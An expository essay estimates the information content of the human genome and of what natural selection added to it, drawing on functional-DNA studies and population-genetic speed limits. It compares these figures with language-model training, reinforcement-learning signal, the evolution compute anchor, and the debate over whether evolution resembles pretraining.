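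The other approach is to look for selection directly. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but selection tends to remove animals with changes to letters that matter. Over millions of years, DNA that matters therefore changes less than the rest.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, applied this idea to insertions and deletions. They lined up the genomes of two mammals and measured the distances between neighbouring insertions or deletions. If nothing removed these mutations, the distances would follow a predictable curve. Real genomes have far more long stretches without insertions or deletions than the curve predicts, and the researchers used the excess to calculate how much DNA is under selection. Humans and mice share about 69 million bases of this DNA, humans and dogs 101 million, and humans and horses 111 million.

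Humans share less functional DNA with more distant relatives because DNA gains and loses function over time. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the functional DNA outside protein-coding genes has gained or lost its function within about 130 million years, whereas the same turnover in protein-coding DNA would take over a billion. They extrapolated to zero evolutionary distance, assuming that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time, and estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is functional today, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2%.

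The Zoonomia project compared the genomes of 240 mammal species letter by letter. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, scored every position in the human genome by how much less it had changed than expected. Compared with ancient, dead transposable elements, which should change freely, they found an excess of at least 332 million slow-changing bases, or 10.7% of the genome. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, gives the same 332 million as 11.6% because he divides by the 2.85 billion bases in the analysis. Christmas and colleagues could confidently identify only 101 million of these bases individually, and 80% of those lay outside the protein-coding parts of genes.

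Zoonomia's data also give some reason to doubt ENCODE's test. Ponting notes that 88% of 15.6 million sites where regulatory proteins attach to human DNA show no sign of conservation across mammals. Some of these sites may have evolved recently, since *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* finds regulatory DNA that is conserved only in primates and that selection still protects in living people. But if most of the sites were important, more of them would probably show signs of conservation.

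*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate, based on differences among living people rather than between species. Harmful variants stay rare, so an excess of rare variants in a class of DNA shows how many mutations in that class are harmful. Di and colleagues excluded regions with little sign of activity. In the remaining 53% of the genome, about 17% of mutations outside protein-coding sequence were harmful. Multiplying these percentages gives 9%, which a correction for bias lowers to 7.7%. Around four-fifths of the harmful mutations reduce fitness by less than one part in a thousand.

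| Estimate | What it counts | Millions of bases | MB at 2 bits per base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCODE, 2012 | Any biochemical activity in any cell type | 2,480 | 620 |
| Christmas and colleagues | Letters that changed unusually little across mammals | at least 332 | at least 83 |
| Di and colleagues | Harmful mutations outside protein-coding DNA | about 215–280 | about 54–70 |
| Rands and colleagues | DNA that resists insertions and deletions | 220–286 | 55–72 |
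| Protein-coding DNA | Letters that specify proteins (1–2% of the genome) | 31–62 | 8–16 |

The three estimates based on selection use different evidence and agree to within a factor of two. ENCODE's larger estimate is the outlier because it measures activity, which helps identify candidates for functional DNA but is a poor measure of what selection has preserved. *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes "junk" as a null hypothesis, meaning that function has to be demonstrated. On that view, the burden of proof is on those who favor the larger estimate. A reasonable estimate for functional DNA is between 55 and 85 MB.

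Even this is too generous, because it allows 2 bits for every functional letter. Cells read protein-coding DNA three letters at a time. Each of the 64 possible triplets stands for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or for "stop". A triplet could store 6 bits, but choosing among 21 outcomes takes at most log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits. Zoonomia's data reflect this redundancy. Christmas and colleagues found 74% of positions conserved where any change of letter would alter the amino acid, compared with 18.5% where no change would.

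Graur's "indifferent" DNA carries even less information. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a study of the worm *C. elegans*, found that selection removes most large insertions, deletions and rearrangements, even between genes. One possible explanation is that some DNA works as a spacer between a gene and the switch that controls it, so that its length matters but its letters don't. If that is common in humans too, the functional fraction is larger than the table suggests, but the amount of information hardly increases. A spacer of 1,000 letters occupies 2,000 bits of capacity, but specifying a length of up to 1,000 takes only about 10 bits.

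### The shortest description

The fourth meaning of information comes from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. An ordinary compressor can't detect the pattern in a million digits of π, but a short program can calculate them, so their complexity is low.

No general method can find this number. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity above a billion bits, and print it. That second program would be much shorter than a billion bits, but a string that complex can't be printed by any program so short. The first program therefore can't exist. A compressor gives only an upper limit, which for the human genome is currently about 539 MB plus the size of the decompression program.

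Dynomight argues that even the exact value would miss what people usually mean by the question, because it would include every accidental letter of junk DNA. Dynomight instead proposes "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity", which considers all the ways to edit a fertilised egg's DNA, including deleting and rearranging parts of it, that would still produce a person who looks and behaves the same. The information in the original genome is the size of the smallest edited genome after each has been compressed as far as possible.

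This definition has the right target, but nobody can measure it. Biologists would need to know which combinations of edits leave a person unchanged, and they can't yet predict the result of many single edits. Testing the combinations on human embryos is out of the question. Dynomight guesses that one could remove at least 75% of the DNA but not more than 98%. Applied to the 12 billion bits in both chromosome copies, that leaves 30 to 375 MB. (The essay prints 60 to 750 MB because it multiplies by 2 bits per letter twice.)

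The pufferfish genome offers a rough check. It is about an eighth the size of the human genome, according to *The genetic information problem*, an essay on a personal website. That is a capacity of just under 100 MB for an animal with a backbone, a brain, eyes and a heart. This makes the lower half of Dynomight's range easier to believe, though it doesn't show that the same capacity would be enough for a human.

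### The brain's share, and the difference from chimpanzees

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much functional DNA the brain uses, partly because there are two ways to count it. Most of the 55 to 85 MB of functional DNA may qualify under a broad count, which includes everything a working brain needs, even genes that other cells also need, such as those for burning sugar and copying DNA. A stricter count includes only the DNA that could be deleted without harming the rest of the body. That would be 5 to 9 MB if it were a tenth of functional DNA, and 27 to 43 MB if it were half. All of these figures are far smaller than the amount of information in the wiring of an adult brain.

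The stricter count suits the comparison with AI better, since a body plan has no obvious counterpart in a language model. It is also the most uncertain number here, because one gene can help shape both a limb and part of the brain, and deleting it would damage both.

Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes gives an estimate of how much changed recently. Dynomight puts their similarity at around 96%, counting insertions and deletions. The remaining 4% is about 124 million letters, or 31 MB at 2 bits each, plus the information needed to locate each difference. Most of these differences must lie in DNA that does nothing. If they were spread evenly, 8 to 11% would fall in functional DNA, or 10 to 13 million letters, about 3 MB. But selection makes differences rarer in functional DNA, and about half of them presumably arose on the chimpanzee side. A fair guess is therefore that one or two megabytes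 of changed functional letters account for everything that separates humans from the common ancestor, across the whole body.

Geneticists have listed many of the most likely candidates. *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* compares three such lists with DNA that regulates genes in the developing cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. This regulatory DNA overlaps with 36% of 2,697 regions that changed unusually fast in the human lineage, 22% of 10,032 deletions found only in humans, and 11% of 1,581 regions from another catalogue of rapid human change. The overlaps show where changes could have affected the brain, but not whether they did.

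Lists like these take up very little space. Each deletion takes about 40 bits to describe, 32 for its position among 3.1 billion bases and 8 for its length, so all 10,032 fit in about 50 kilobytes. One such deletion can still disable a gene, so the number of bits doesn't indicate the size of the effect.

People can also easily credit one genetic change with too much. A 92-letter deletion disabled the human copy of CMAH, a gene for an enzyme that modifies a sugar on the surface of cells. Other great apes have the gene intact, and researchers once speculated that its loss explained the growth of the human brain. Christmas and colleagues found that 40 of the 239 species they checked have lost the gene, in ten separate lineages, including seals, weasels and some bats.

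### Does development add information?

One reaction to these numbers is that they are absurdly small, so the information must come from somewhere else. *The genetic information problem* notes that the genome, at about 750 MB, takes up less space than an electron-microscope reconstruction of a single neuron. The essay also compares a row of 10,000 numbers, all 1s, which fills 80 kilobytes of computer memory, with a cube of 1s that is 10,000 on a side and would fill more than 7 terabytes. A single line of code describes the whole cube, so the comparison shows a large difference in storage but hardly any difference in information.

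The essay's own solution is better. Simple rules can produce endless detail when applied repeatedly. For example, a formula that takes 25 bytes to write can generate a Julia set, a shape with new detail at every magnification, by repeatedly squaring a number and adding a constant. Development works in a similar way. Some people conclude that development, and protein folding in particular, adds design information that the genome lacks.

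Defenders of the genome-size argument reply that an intricate process can produce any amount of detail but can't direct it toward a particular result. Some video games generate a landscape from a starting number, called the seed. Suppose a player wants an arrangement of hills that appears in one landscape out of a million. She will have to try about a million seeds, and picking out one that works takes about 20 bits of information, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A more elaborate generator would give her more scenery, but it wouldn't shorten the search unless its programmers had made it favor those hills.

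Random DNA produces random chains of amino acids, which fold under the same complicated physics as any other chain, but the resulting shapes are almost always useless. Selection had to find the rare DNA sequences whose proteins do something helpful. Similarly, the brain has an innate connection that reduces heat production when the body is short of food. Protein chemistry doesn't make this connection any more likely than a useless one that raises goosebumps when food is short, so some of the genome's limited information must specify the useful one.

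In symbols, with K for the length of the shortest description and c for a small constant:

K(body) ≤ K(genome) + K(everything else development uses) + c

This doesn't hold exactly, because development isn't deterministic. Chance determines where many of a neuron's small branches go, so describing one particular adult body down to the last branch takes far more bits than the genome contains. The extra bits are noise that evolution didn't select, and they differ between identical twins.

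Learning, unlike folding, brings in information from outside. An animal that remembers where the food is has information in its brain that was never in its DNA and is not noise. The genome therefore limits what evolution can build in, but not what an adult can know.

### The egg, the womb and chemical marks on DNA

A better objection concerns the "everything else development uses" part of the inequality, which includes the egg cell, the womb and the laws of physics. An alien with a human genome on a disk and no knowledge of cells couldn't grow a person from it. Similarly, lizard DNA in a human egg would almost certainly not produce a lizard.

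Some of the proposed extra sources of information don't add any. The capacity figure already includes the enormous number of combinations in which genes interact, just as ten on-off switches hold only 10 bits despite their 1,024 possible settings. DNA's folding inside the nucleus affects which genes are active, but *The genetic information problem* notes that this arrangement is lost when egg and sperm nuclei fuse.

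DNA methylation is a more serious candidate. Cells attach small chemical tags to DNA, mostly where a C comes before a G, and the tags help keep genes switched off. The human genome has about 28 million such places. If each is either tagged or untagged, they could hold 28 million bits, or 3.5 MB. Like the 775 MB for DNA, this is an upper limit. Children must inherit much less, since the early embryo erases most of the tags and then adds new ones, largely under the direction of its DNA.

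Besides nuclear DNA, the egg supplies the machinery that reads it, a starting stock of proteins and RNA, and the mitochondria, whose own small chromosome adds about 4 kilobytes. No one knows how many bits the rest amounts to. But the mother's cells made nearly all of these molecules by following her DNA, so a description of the egg would largely repeat what is in the genome. The same is true of the womb, and a child carried by a surrogate mother still takes after its genetic parents. The egg could store much of the information accumulated through evolution only if eggs differed in ways that don't depend on DNA and passed those differences on faithfully for many generations.

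The length of the shortest description of something depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes one word in a programming language that has a sort command and many lines in one that doesn't. Similarly, a genome is short partly because the egg already has the machinery to turn triplets of DNA letters into proteins. A megabyte of DNA and a megabyte of computer code therefore don't represent equal amounts of design, and claims that a human is simpler than some familiar piece of software don't mean much. Comparing a human with a chimpanzee is much safer, because their cells read DNA in almost exactly the same way.

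Comparing the genome with the code that trains a language model is rough but fair, because both sizes leave out things the genome and the code depend on. The code can be short because it relies on a programming language, large libraries and a chip that other people designed. Its size excludes these, just as the size of the genome excludes the egg. Neither omission is likely to hide as much information as a large model's weights, which occupy hundreds of gigabytes or more. To make up that difference, the egg would have to carry thousands of times as much inherited information as the DNA does.

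## How fast selection adds information, and how much computation it took

Selection had to build up the genome's 55 to 85 MB of functional DNA a little at a time, using only differences in how many offspring survived and bred. Population geneticists have argued since the 1950s about how fast it could have done so. Estimates range from about one bit per generation for a whole species to hundreds or thousands.

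### The one-bit limit

Suppose a fraction s of each generation's offspring survives to breed. A genetic variant spreads fastest if every offspring that carries it survives, in which case its share of the population grows by a factor of 1/s. If half the offspring survive, the share can at most double. A variant carried by one animal in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to reach everyone. Picking out one possibility in 1,024 takes 10 bits, so selection has supplied at most one bit per generation. In general:

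bits per generation ≤ log₂(1/s)

If couples have 16 offspring and two survive, s is 1/8 and the limit is 3 bits.

In 1957 J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, approached the problem by counting the deaths selection requires. If p is a new variant's share of the population, and animals without it are less likely to survive by a small fraction c, then each generation selection kills a fraction c(1 − p) of the population and raises the variant's share by about c × p(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives the deaths per unit increase in share, 1/p, which doesn't depend on c. Adding these up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives total deaths of ln(1/p₀) times the population size, or about 7 times for a variant that starts at one in 1,024. Stronger selection spreads the variant faster but takes the same number of deaths. This is the simplest case, with one gene copy per animal.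 For animals with two copies, Haldane estimated that total deaths are often 30 times the population size, and guessed that one gene replaces another about every 300 generations.

Motoo Kimura, another population geneticist, connected those deaths to information. He defined the information in a genetic change as −log₂ of its probability of arising by chance, which is log₂(1/p₀) for a variant with starting share p₀. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that this is Haldane's cost in different units. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961), he took 0.199 as the typical loss of fitness per generation while new variants replace old ones. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 MB, in the 500 million years since the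 Cambrian began.

*Natural selection and gene substitution* (Kimura and Crow, 1969) reports an objection to Haldane's count from the mathematician William Feller, who argued that the true cost might be much lower because Haldane had neglected how population size changes as a fitter type spreads.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995. He measures information in bodies and behaviour, not in DNA. A species with only blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit. With N offspring per couple, he finds that this information can't grow by more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is the formula above with s = 2/N. All traits share this limit, so selection for disease resistance leaves less for the brain. Worden admits that his proof isn't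 rigorous, and he allows brief exceptions, such as when the descendants of blind moles switch an old set of eye genes back on.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the argument to AI researchers in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He put the limit for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, shared by the whole gene pool, because many mammals have more than four offspring per couple but survival also depends on luck.

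### How much DNA selection can protect from mutation

Mutation keeps eroding the information that selection adds. Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much DNA selection can protect, starting from the rule "one mutation, one death", which says that each harmful mutation causes one death on average, however mild it is. A mutation that always kills disappears after one death, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10⁸ per generation, so a genome with 10⁸ functional bases gains about one harmful mutation each time it is copied. Yudkowsky took this to be the most that one bit of selection could remove. At 2 bits per base, that would limit the functional genome to 25 MB.

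Yudkowsky withdrew this calculation after a simulation he wrote to check it contradicted the result. In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he explains that one death can remove many mutations. Suppose animals carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The half with the fewest mutations carry about 92 on average. If only they breed, the average falls by about 8, so each animal can gain about 8 new mutations per generation without the average rising above 100, even though only half the animals die.

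With G functional bases and a mutation rate of μ per base, each animal gains μG new mutations, while selection can remove a number proportional to √G. The two balance when G is proportional to 1/μ², not 1/μ. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, that allows about 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times more than the human genome contains. No real population gets near this, because the calculation assumes random mating and the removal of exactly the worst half. But it shows that "one mutation, one death" doesn't lead to a 25 MB limit. Comparisons between species also give estimates of 220 to 330 million functional bases, two or three times Yudkowsky's maximum.

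Graur's argument against ENCODE's 80% figure is based on mutation load, the loss of average fitness due to harmful mutations. If such mutations act independently and each child has U new ones, average fitness settles at e^(−U) times that of a person with no harmful mutations. If a couple with no harmful mutations needs two children to replace itself, an average couple needs 2e^U. A child has about 60 new mutations across both copies of its genome. If 80% of letters mattered and every change to them did harm, about 50 of these mutations would be harmful and each couple would need 10²² children. Graur allowed for the many changes to functional DNA that do no harm, and concluded in 2017 that at most 25% of the genome could be functional.

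However, the simple formula gives an implausible result even if only 8% of letters matter, as Rands and colleagues found. A child would then have about five harmful new mutations, and each couple would still need 300 children. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens object that the formula compares people with a mutation-free person, who has never existed. It makes more sense to compare the fittest living people with the average. Suppose each harmful mutation lowers fitness by one part in a thousand. With five new ones per child, people end up carrying about 5,000 each, with a standard deviation of about 70. Someone with 200 fewer than average, which is rare, would have only 22% more surviving children than average. Any mammal can produce that many, so the load argument is a poor reason to reject a large functional fraction, and the comparisons between species are much better evidence.

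### Why sex may raise the speed limit

The Cambridge physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction lets selection add far more than one bit of information per generation. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good positions. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. Each child takes roughly half its positions from each parent.

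Suppose G is 10⁸ and the positions start out random. Animals then have 50 million good positions on average, with a standard deviation of √G / 2 = 5,000. The better half have about 4,000 more than average, so the population's average rises by about 4,000 in one generation. Recombination shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain nearly as much again. The gain per generation is therefore proportional to √G, and almost the whole genome is good after about 2√G, or 20,000, generations. Without recombination, copies of the best genome soon take over, and further gains depend on new mutations. MacKay found that the population then gains roughly one bit per generation.

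MacKay's result is consistent with the derivation of the one-bit limit, because that derivation considers only a single variant. If half the offspring survive, no variant can more than double its share in one generation. But when an animal survives, this helps every good variant it carries, so thousands of variants can spread at the same time.

Worden calls MacKay's model irrelevant to real organisms. He objects that nobody could identify its "good" positions by looking at a genome or an animal. His main objection is that the model adds up fitness position by position, whereas a protein's shape depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing. He says fitness is at least a product of many factors, so it is zero if any one of them is zero.

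MacKay's model mostly holds even if the effects of genes on fitness multiply instead of adding. If many genes each multiply fitness by slightly more or less than 1, the logarithm of fitness is a sum, and the same animals still make up the fitter half. The model fails when one fault makes everything else useless. This describes building a new organ fairly well, but it poorly describes height or disease resistance, where thousands of variants have small effects.

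Worden also considers a new trait, such as an electric sense in a fish, that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. All 40 bits would almost never arise together by chance, so he divides the trait into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2% in fitness. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread from one-sixteenth of the population to half, so the whole trait takes 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. He can't see how sex would speed this up, and he is probably right for stages that must come in order. But in a sexual population, selection can act on unrelated traits in parallel. If 1,000 independent variants, each worth 2%, spread from one-sixteenth to half in those 130 generations, they add 3 bits each, or about 23 bits per generation in total. The standard deviation of fitness would be at most about 30%, which is high but not absurd.

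### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive a limit that doesn't depend on fitness adding up. They define information as the difference that selection makes to the probable outcomes of evolution:

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ / φ)

The sum covers all possible outcomes, where ψ is an outcome's probability with selection and φ is its probability under mutation and chance alone. Suppose a position has two variants that would be equally common without selection. If selection makes the better one certain, D is 1 bit. If it only makes the better one twice as common as the other, D is about 0.08 bits.

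They prove that the information in a population can grow in one generation by at most

k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents and 1 in asexual species. C measures how much fitness varies, and is 1 bit if half the animals breed equally and the rest don't breed. The limit is then up to N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's, because reproduction involves N separate choices of a parent (or pair of parents) and selection can bias each one.

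Only weak selection comes close to this limit. Without selection, a new variant that appears in one animal out of 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over. If only its carrier may breed, the variant takes over at once, which gains log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6 bits, or one bit per unit of cost. Most of that cost comes from making the takeover fast. A slight advantage changes the variant's final chances much less, but its cost is so small that it can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Earlier researchers found much stricter limits because their models left out chance.

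Weak selection also maintains information at a lower cost of selection. Hledík and colleagues calculate that strong selection can maintain about 0.7/μ bits per unit of cost, or 70 million bits at a mutation rate μ of 10⁻⁸. Weak selection can maintain up to N / (μ(1 + 4Nμ)) bits per unit of cost. For a population N of 10,000, that is about 10¹² bits, far more than the genome can hold. They also simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 positions and a 1% advantage for each good variant. Selection maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation, with each position carrying less than a tenth of a bit.

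In another example, a population of 10,000 with C = 0.03 gains 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably undid earlier gains. They also leave open how much information any real genome maintains.

### What the limits allow since the split from chimpanzees

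The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly 250,000 generations ago. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 250,000 bits to the human lineage, or about 31 kilobytes (KB). This estimate varies enormously between models.

| Model | Main assumptions | Most that selection could add |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | New variants replace old ones at a typical cost of 0.29 bits per generation | 9 KB |
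| Worden, with four offspring per couple | Two offspring survive, and all traits share one budget | 31 KB |
| MacKay | 10⁸ positions start out random, their effects add up, and the better half breeds | 12.5 MB, nearly all of it within 20,000 generations |
| Hledík and colleagues, using their example | A population of 10,000, with weak selection that is never wasted or reversed | 19 MB |

MacKay's figure of 4,000 bits per generation is far too high for human evolution since the split from chimpanzees. Over 250,000 generations it would add up to 125 MB, ten times what the genome in his model can hold. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was already a viable ape, so most of its functional letters were already good. The gain per generation depends on how many positions still vary. With 100,000 varying positions instead of 100 million, it falls to about 130 bits, and it keeps falling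 unless mutation supplies more useful variants.

One or two megabytes of functional letters probably changed on the human side, which is 30 to 60 times the one-bit figure. But many of those letters may have changed by chance, with little or no effect on fitness, so the difference between the two genomes doesn't establish how much information selection added.

A genome can also have more functional letters than the number of bits that selection supplied. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in the comments on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. In his example, a program's code is mostly random, and a programmer may fix K bits of it. In one sense the program then contains only K bits of design, but the fixes work together with the random code, so changing almost any bit might break it.

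In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) model a genome of 5 million random letters in which the effect of every letter depends on all the others. Evolution stops after about 17 helpful mutations, when any further single change would lower fitness. Counting the letters that selection now protects would give 10 million bits, but selection has changed only one letter in 300,000. If no letters interacted, selection would have to correct about three-quarters of them. Real genes interact much less than those in the model, but they do interact, so real genomes lie somewhere in between. The 55 to 85 MB of functional DNA is therefore an upper estimate of the information selection added.

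Worden concludes from his limit that the human brain contains very little new design. He assigns a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain, which gives about 10 million bits over 100 million generations of animal evolution. At the same rate, the 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees would add 3 KB. He infers that language must have reused abilities that other primates already had. The 3 KB figure depends on a disputed limit and a guess at the brain's share of it, but his inference doesn't depend on the exact number. Even 19 MB would be small next to the weights of a large language model.

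### Bits per training signal

Training a language model supplies information much faster than selection does. In pretraining, the model learns from the token that actually came next. If it treats 65,536 possible tokens as equally likely, that token supplies 16 bits. As the model's predictions improve, each token supplies less information. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. At that rate, it would take about 83,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, to supply the 250,000 bits that the one-bit limit allows selection to have added since the split from chimpanzees.

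Ord checks his estimate against GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It has roughly 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it trained on roughly 10¹³ tokens, so it has about 3 bits of capacity per training token. The check is rough because a model may not fill its capacity. Also, much of what is surprising in text is accidental, such as a stranger's phone number, and learning it does little to improve the model's other predictions.

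Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward supplies at most one bit per episode. If the model passes with probability p, the result is worth

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit per episode when the model passes half the time, and 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred. An episode can run to 10,000 tokens, so even at best the reward supplies 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested this difference on small networks that had to memorise answers. Giving a network the right answer out of n supplies log₂ n bits, while telling it only "right" or "wrong" supplies at most one. The results were clear for simple networks, but the test didn't establish the same pattern in transformers, the architecture behind language models.

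Reinforcement learning has improved large models a great deal, although by these numbers it should barely work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this as a serious puzzle. Reinforcement learning may work partly because a capable model needs very little new information to behave differently. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, provides evidence for this. For a layer with 17 million weights, the smallest LoRA add-on has 8,192 numbers. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), reinforcement learning performs about as well with even the smallest add-ons as it does when it changes all the weights.

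*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a more extreme version, TinyLoRA, which can reduce the whole update to a single trainable number. If that number has 16 bits, training can only choose among 65,536 versions of the model. Such a small update can still matter because the pretrained weights already contain nearly everything the model needs to make use of it. Similarly, a few kilobytes of genetic change could have large effects on what was already an ape brain.

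Of the two kinds of training, reinforcement learning resembles selection more closely. Under the general limit, each birth resembles an episode, and a population of N can supply up to about N bits per generation (twice that if selection acts on both parents). Under the one-bit limit, all the lives in a generation together supply as much information as one episode.

### The evolution anchor

If selection adds so little information per life, evolution must have used an immense amount of computation to produce the human brain. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the total in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her estimate, which she called the evolution anchor, covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons.

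Cotra multiplied the time available by the computation going on at any moment. Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, which is on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds. For the rest she used nematodes, tiny worms such as *C. elegans*. About 10²¹ of them are alive at once, and she assumed that each nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations per second, for a total of 10²⁵. The 7 billion people she counted, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, add up to slightly less than that, and for most of the past there were far fewer people or none. She therefore let nematodes stand for the average animal:

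10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

Developers seldom publish how much computation they use, but one can estimate it from the hardware. Half a million chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second for 100 days perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The largest training runs of 2026 probably use between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations, 10 to 100 trillion times fewer than the evolution anchor.

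Evolution looks even more wasteful per bit. If it took 10⁴¹ operations to write 5 × 10⁸ bits of functional DNA, each bit took about 10³² operations. Training a model of GPT-4's size on 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 2 trillion for each bit of capacity. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the anchor includes every animal, and most of them were not human ancestors. Still, even if evolution took 10⁴¹ operations, that alone is no reason to expect AI developers to need anything close to that number. Cotra gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

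The anchor may also underestimate the computation needed to repeat evolution on a computer, because it counts nervous systems but not the world around them. A simulated worm needs a body, soil, food and predators. At 10⁴ operations per second and 100 updates per second, each update gets only 100 operations, hardly enough to move a few grains of soil. If each animal's surroundings took 10⁹ operations per second, the total would rise to 10⁴⁶ operations. Engineers could reduce the computation by using much cruder worlds, selecting directly for intelligence and skipping the many generations in which selection mostly improved resistance to parasites. No one knows how much these reductions would offset the computation added by simulating the environment.

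Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that evolution's success on Earth doesn't show that a search of this size is usually enough to produce intelligence. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. If it succeeds on one suitable planet in a million, someone who repeats the whole process should expect to need a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ operations.

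Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence less open to this objection. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of them became intelligent. Humans would exist whether or not crows could use tools, so the intelligence of crows suggests that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't cover the steps that all these animals share, such as the origin of neurons, or the last step to human intelligence, which happened only once. The conclusion also depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. On one view, a theory is more probable if it implies that more observers exist, which favours the idea that intelligence evolves easily. On the main alternative, observers learn much less from their own existence, and Earth's history could still be the result of great luck.

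## Whether evolution is a form of pretraining

A language model finishes pretraining with a great deal of knowledge and skill that all its later learning builds on. Many animals also begin life with abilities they have never practised. Several AI researchers have therefore suggested that evolution did for animals roughly what pretraining does for models, although they differ on how literally to take the comparison.

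Buckman takes the analogy most literally, pairing gradient descent with evolution and in-context learning with lifetime learning. His main reason is that this pairing removes most of the usual contrasts between human and machine learning. Teaching a model a new skill by changing its weights takes a large dataset, while a person may need only a few examples. But a trained model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context. Training a model on one skill can ruin its performance on another. People rarely lose skills so suddenly, but Buckman thinks evolution can "forget" in the same way.

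Karpathy draws the analogy more loosely in his October 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast. He gives the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth and can't have learned to do so by trial and error. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it is the practical way for engineers to reach a similar starting point, with knowledge and intelligence already in place. But he also says that pretraining produces a different kind of mind from an animal's. The model learns to imitate text that people wrote, and he compares the result to a ghost or spirit.

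Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that he didn't think pretraining had a human counterpart, though he saw some similarity to both evolution and childhood. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning. His reason was that a language model starts from random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs.

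### The size argument

The standard objection to the comparison, which Patel makes in his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that the genome is too small. Pretraining stores what a model has learned in its weights, and the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte (Patel uses 3 GB, its size as a text file), so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model's weights in DNA. Patel therefore prefers to compare evolution with the choice of settings and loss functions.

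Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, which take up 10 TB at 2 bytes each. One copy of the genome could hold 775 MB, about 13,000 times less. The DNA that affects the organism amounts to 55 to 85 MB, more than 100,000 times less than the parameters. No plausible correction to the genome's size would close this gap.

The figure for the model is easier to dispute, because a file's size is only an upper limit on the information it contains. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. If that worked for a model with 5 trillion parameters, the remaining weights would take up 1 TB, and a record of which ones remained would add about 0.3 TB. The total would still be 1,700 times the genome's capacity. A reader of Buckman's essay suggested that the working core of a language model is much smaller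 than its parameter count implies, and that engineers use so many weights because large grids of numbers are convenient to train. That may be right, but nobody has isolated such a core, so its size is unknown. Buckman concedes that a model's weights may contain more information than biology puts into DNA.

The size argument also relies on the unstated assumption that passing on a trained network requires a list of its weights. But a short rule can sometimes replace a long list, as it can for the digits of π. If such a rule could generate a trained brain's weights, a small genome could encode the rule, and animals could inherit a trained network.

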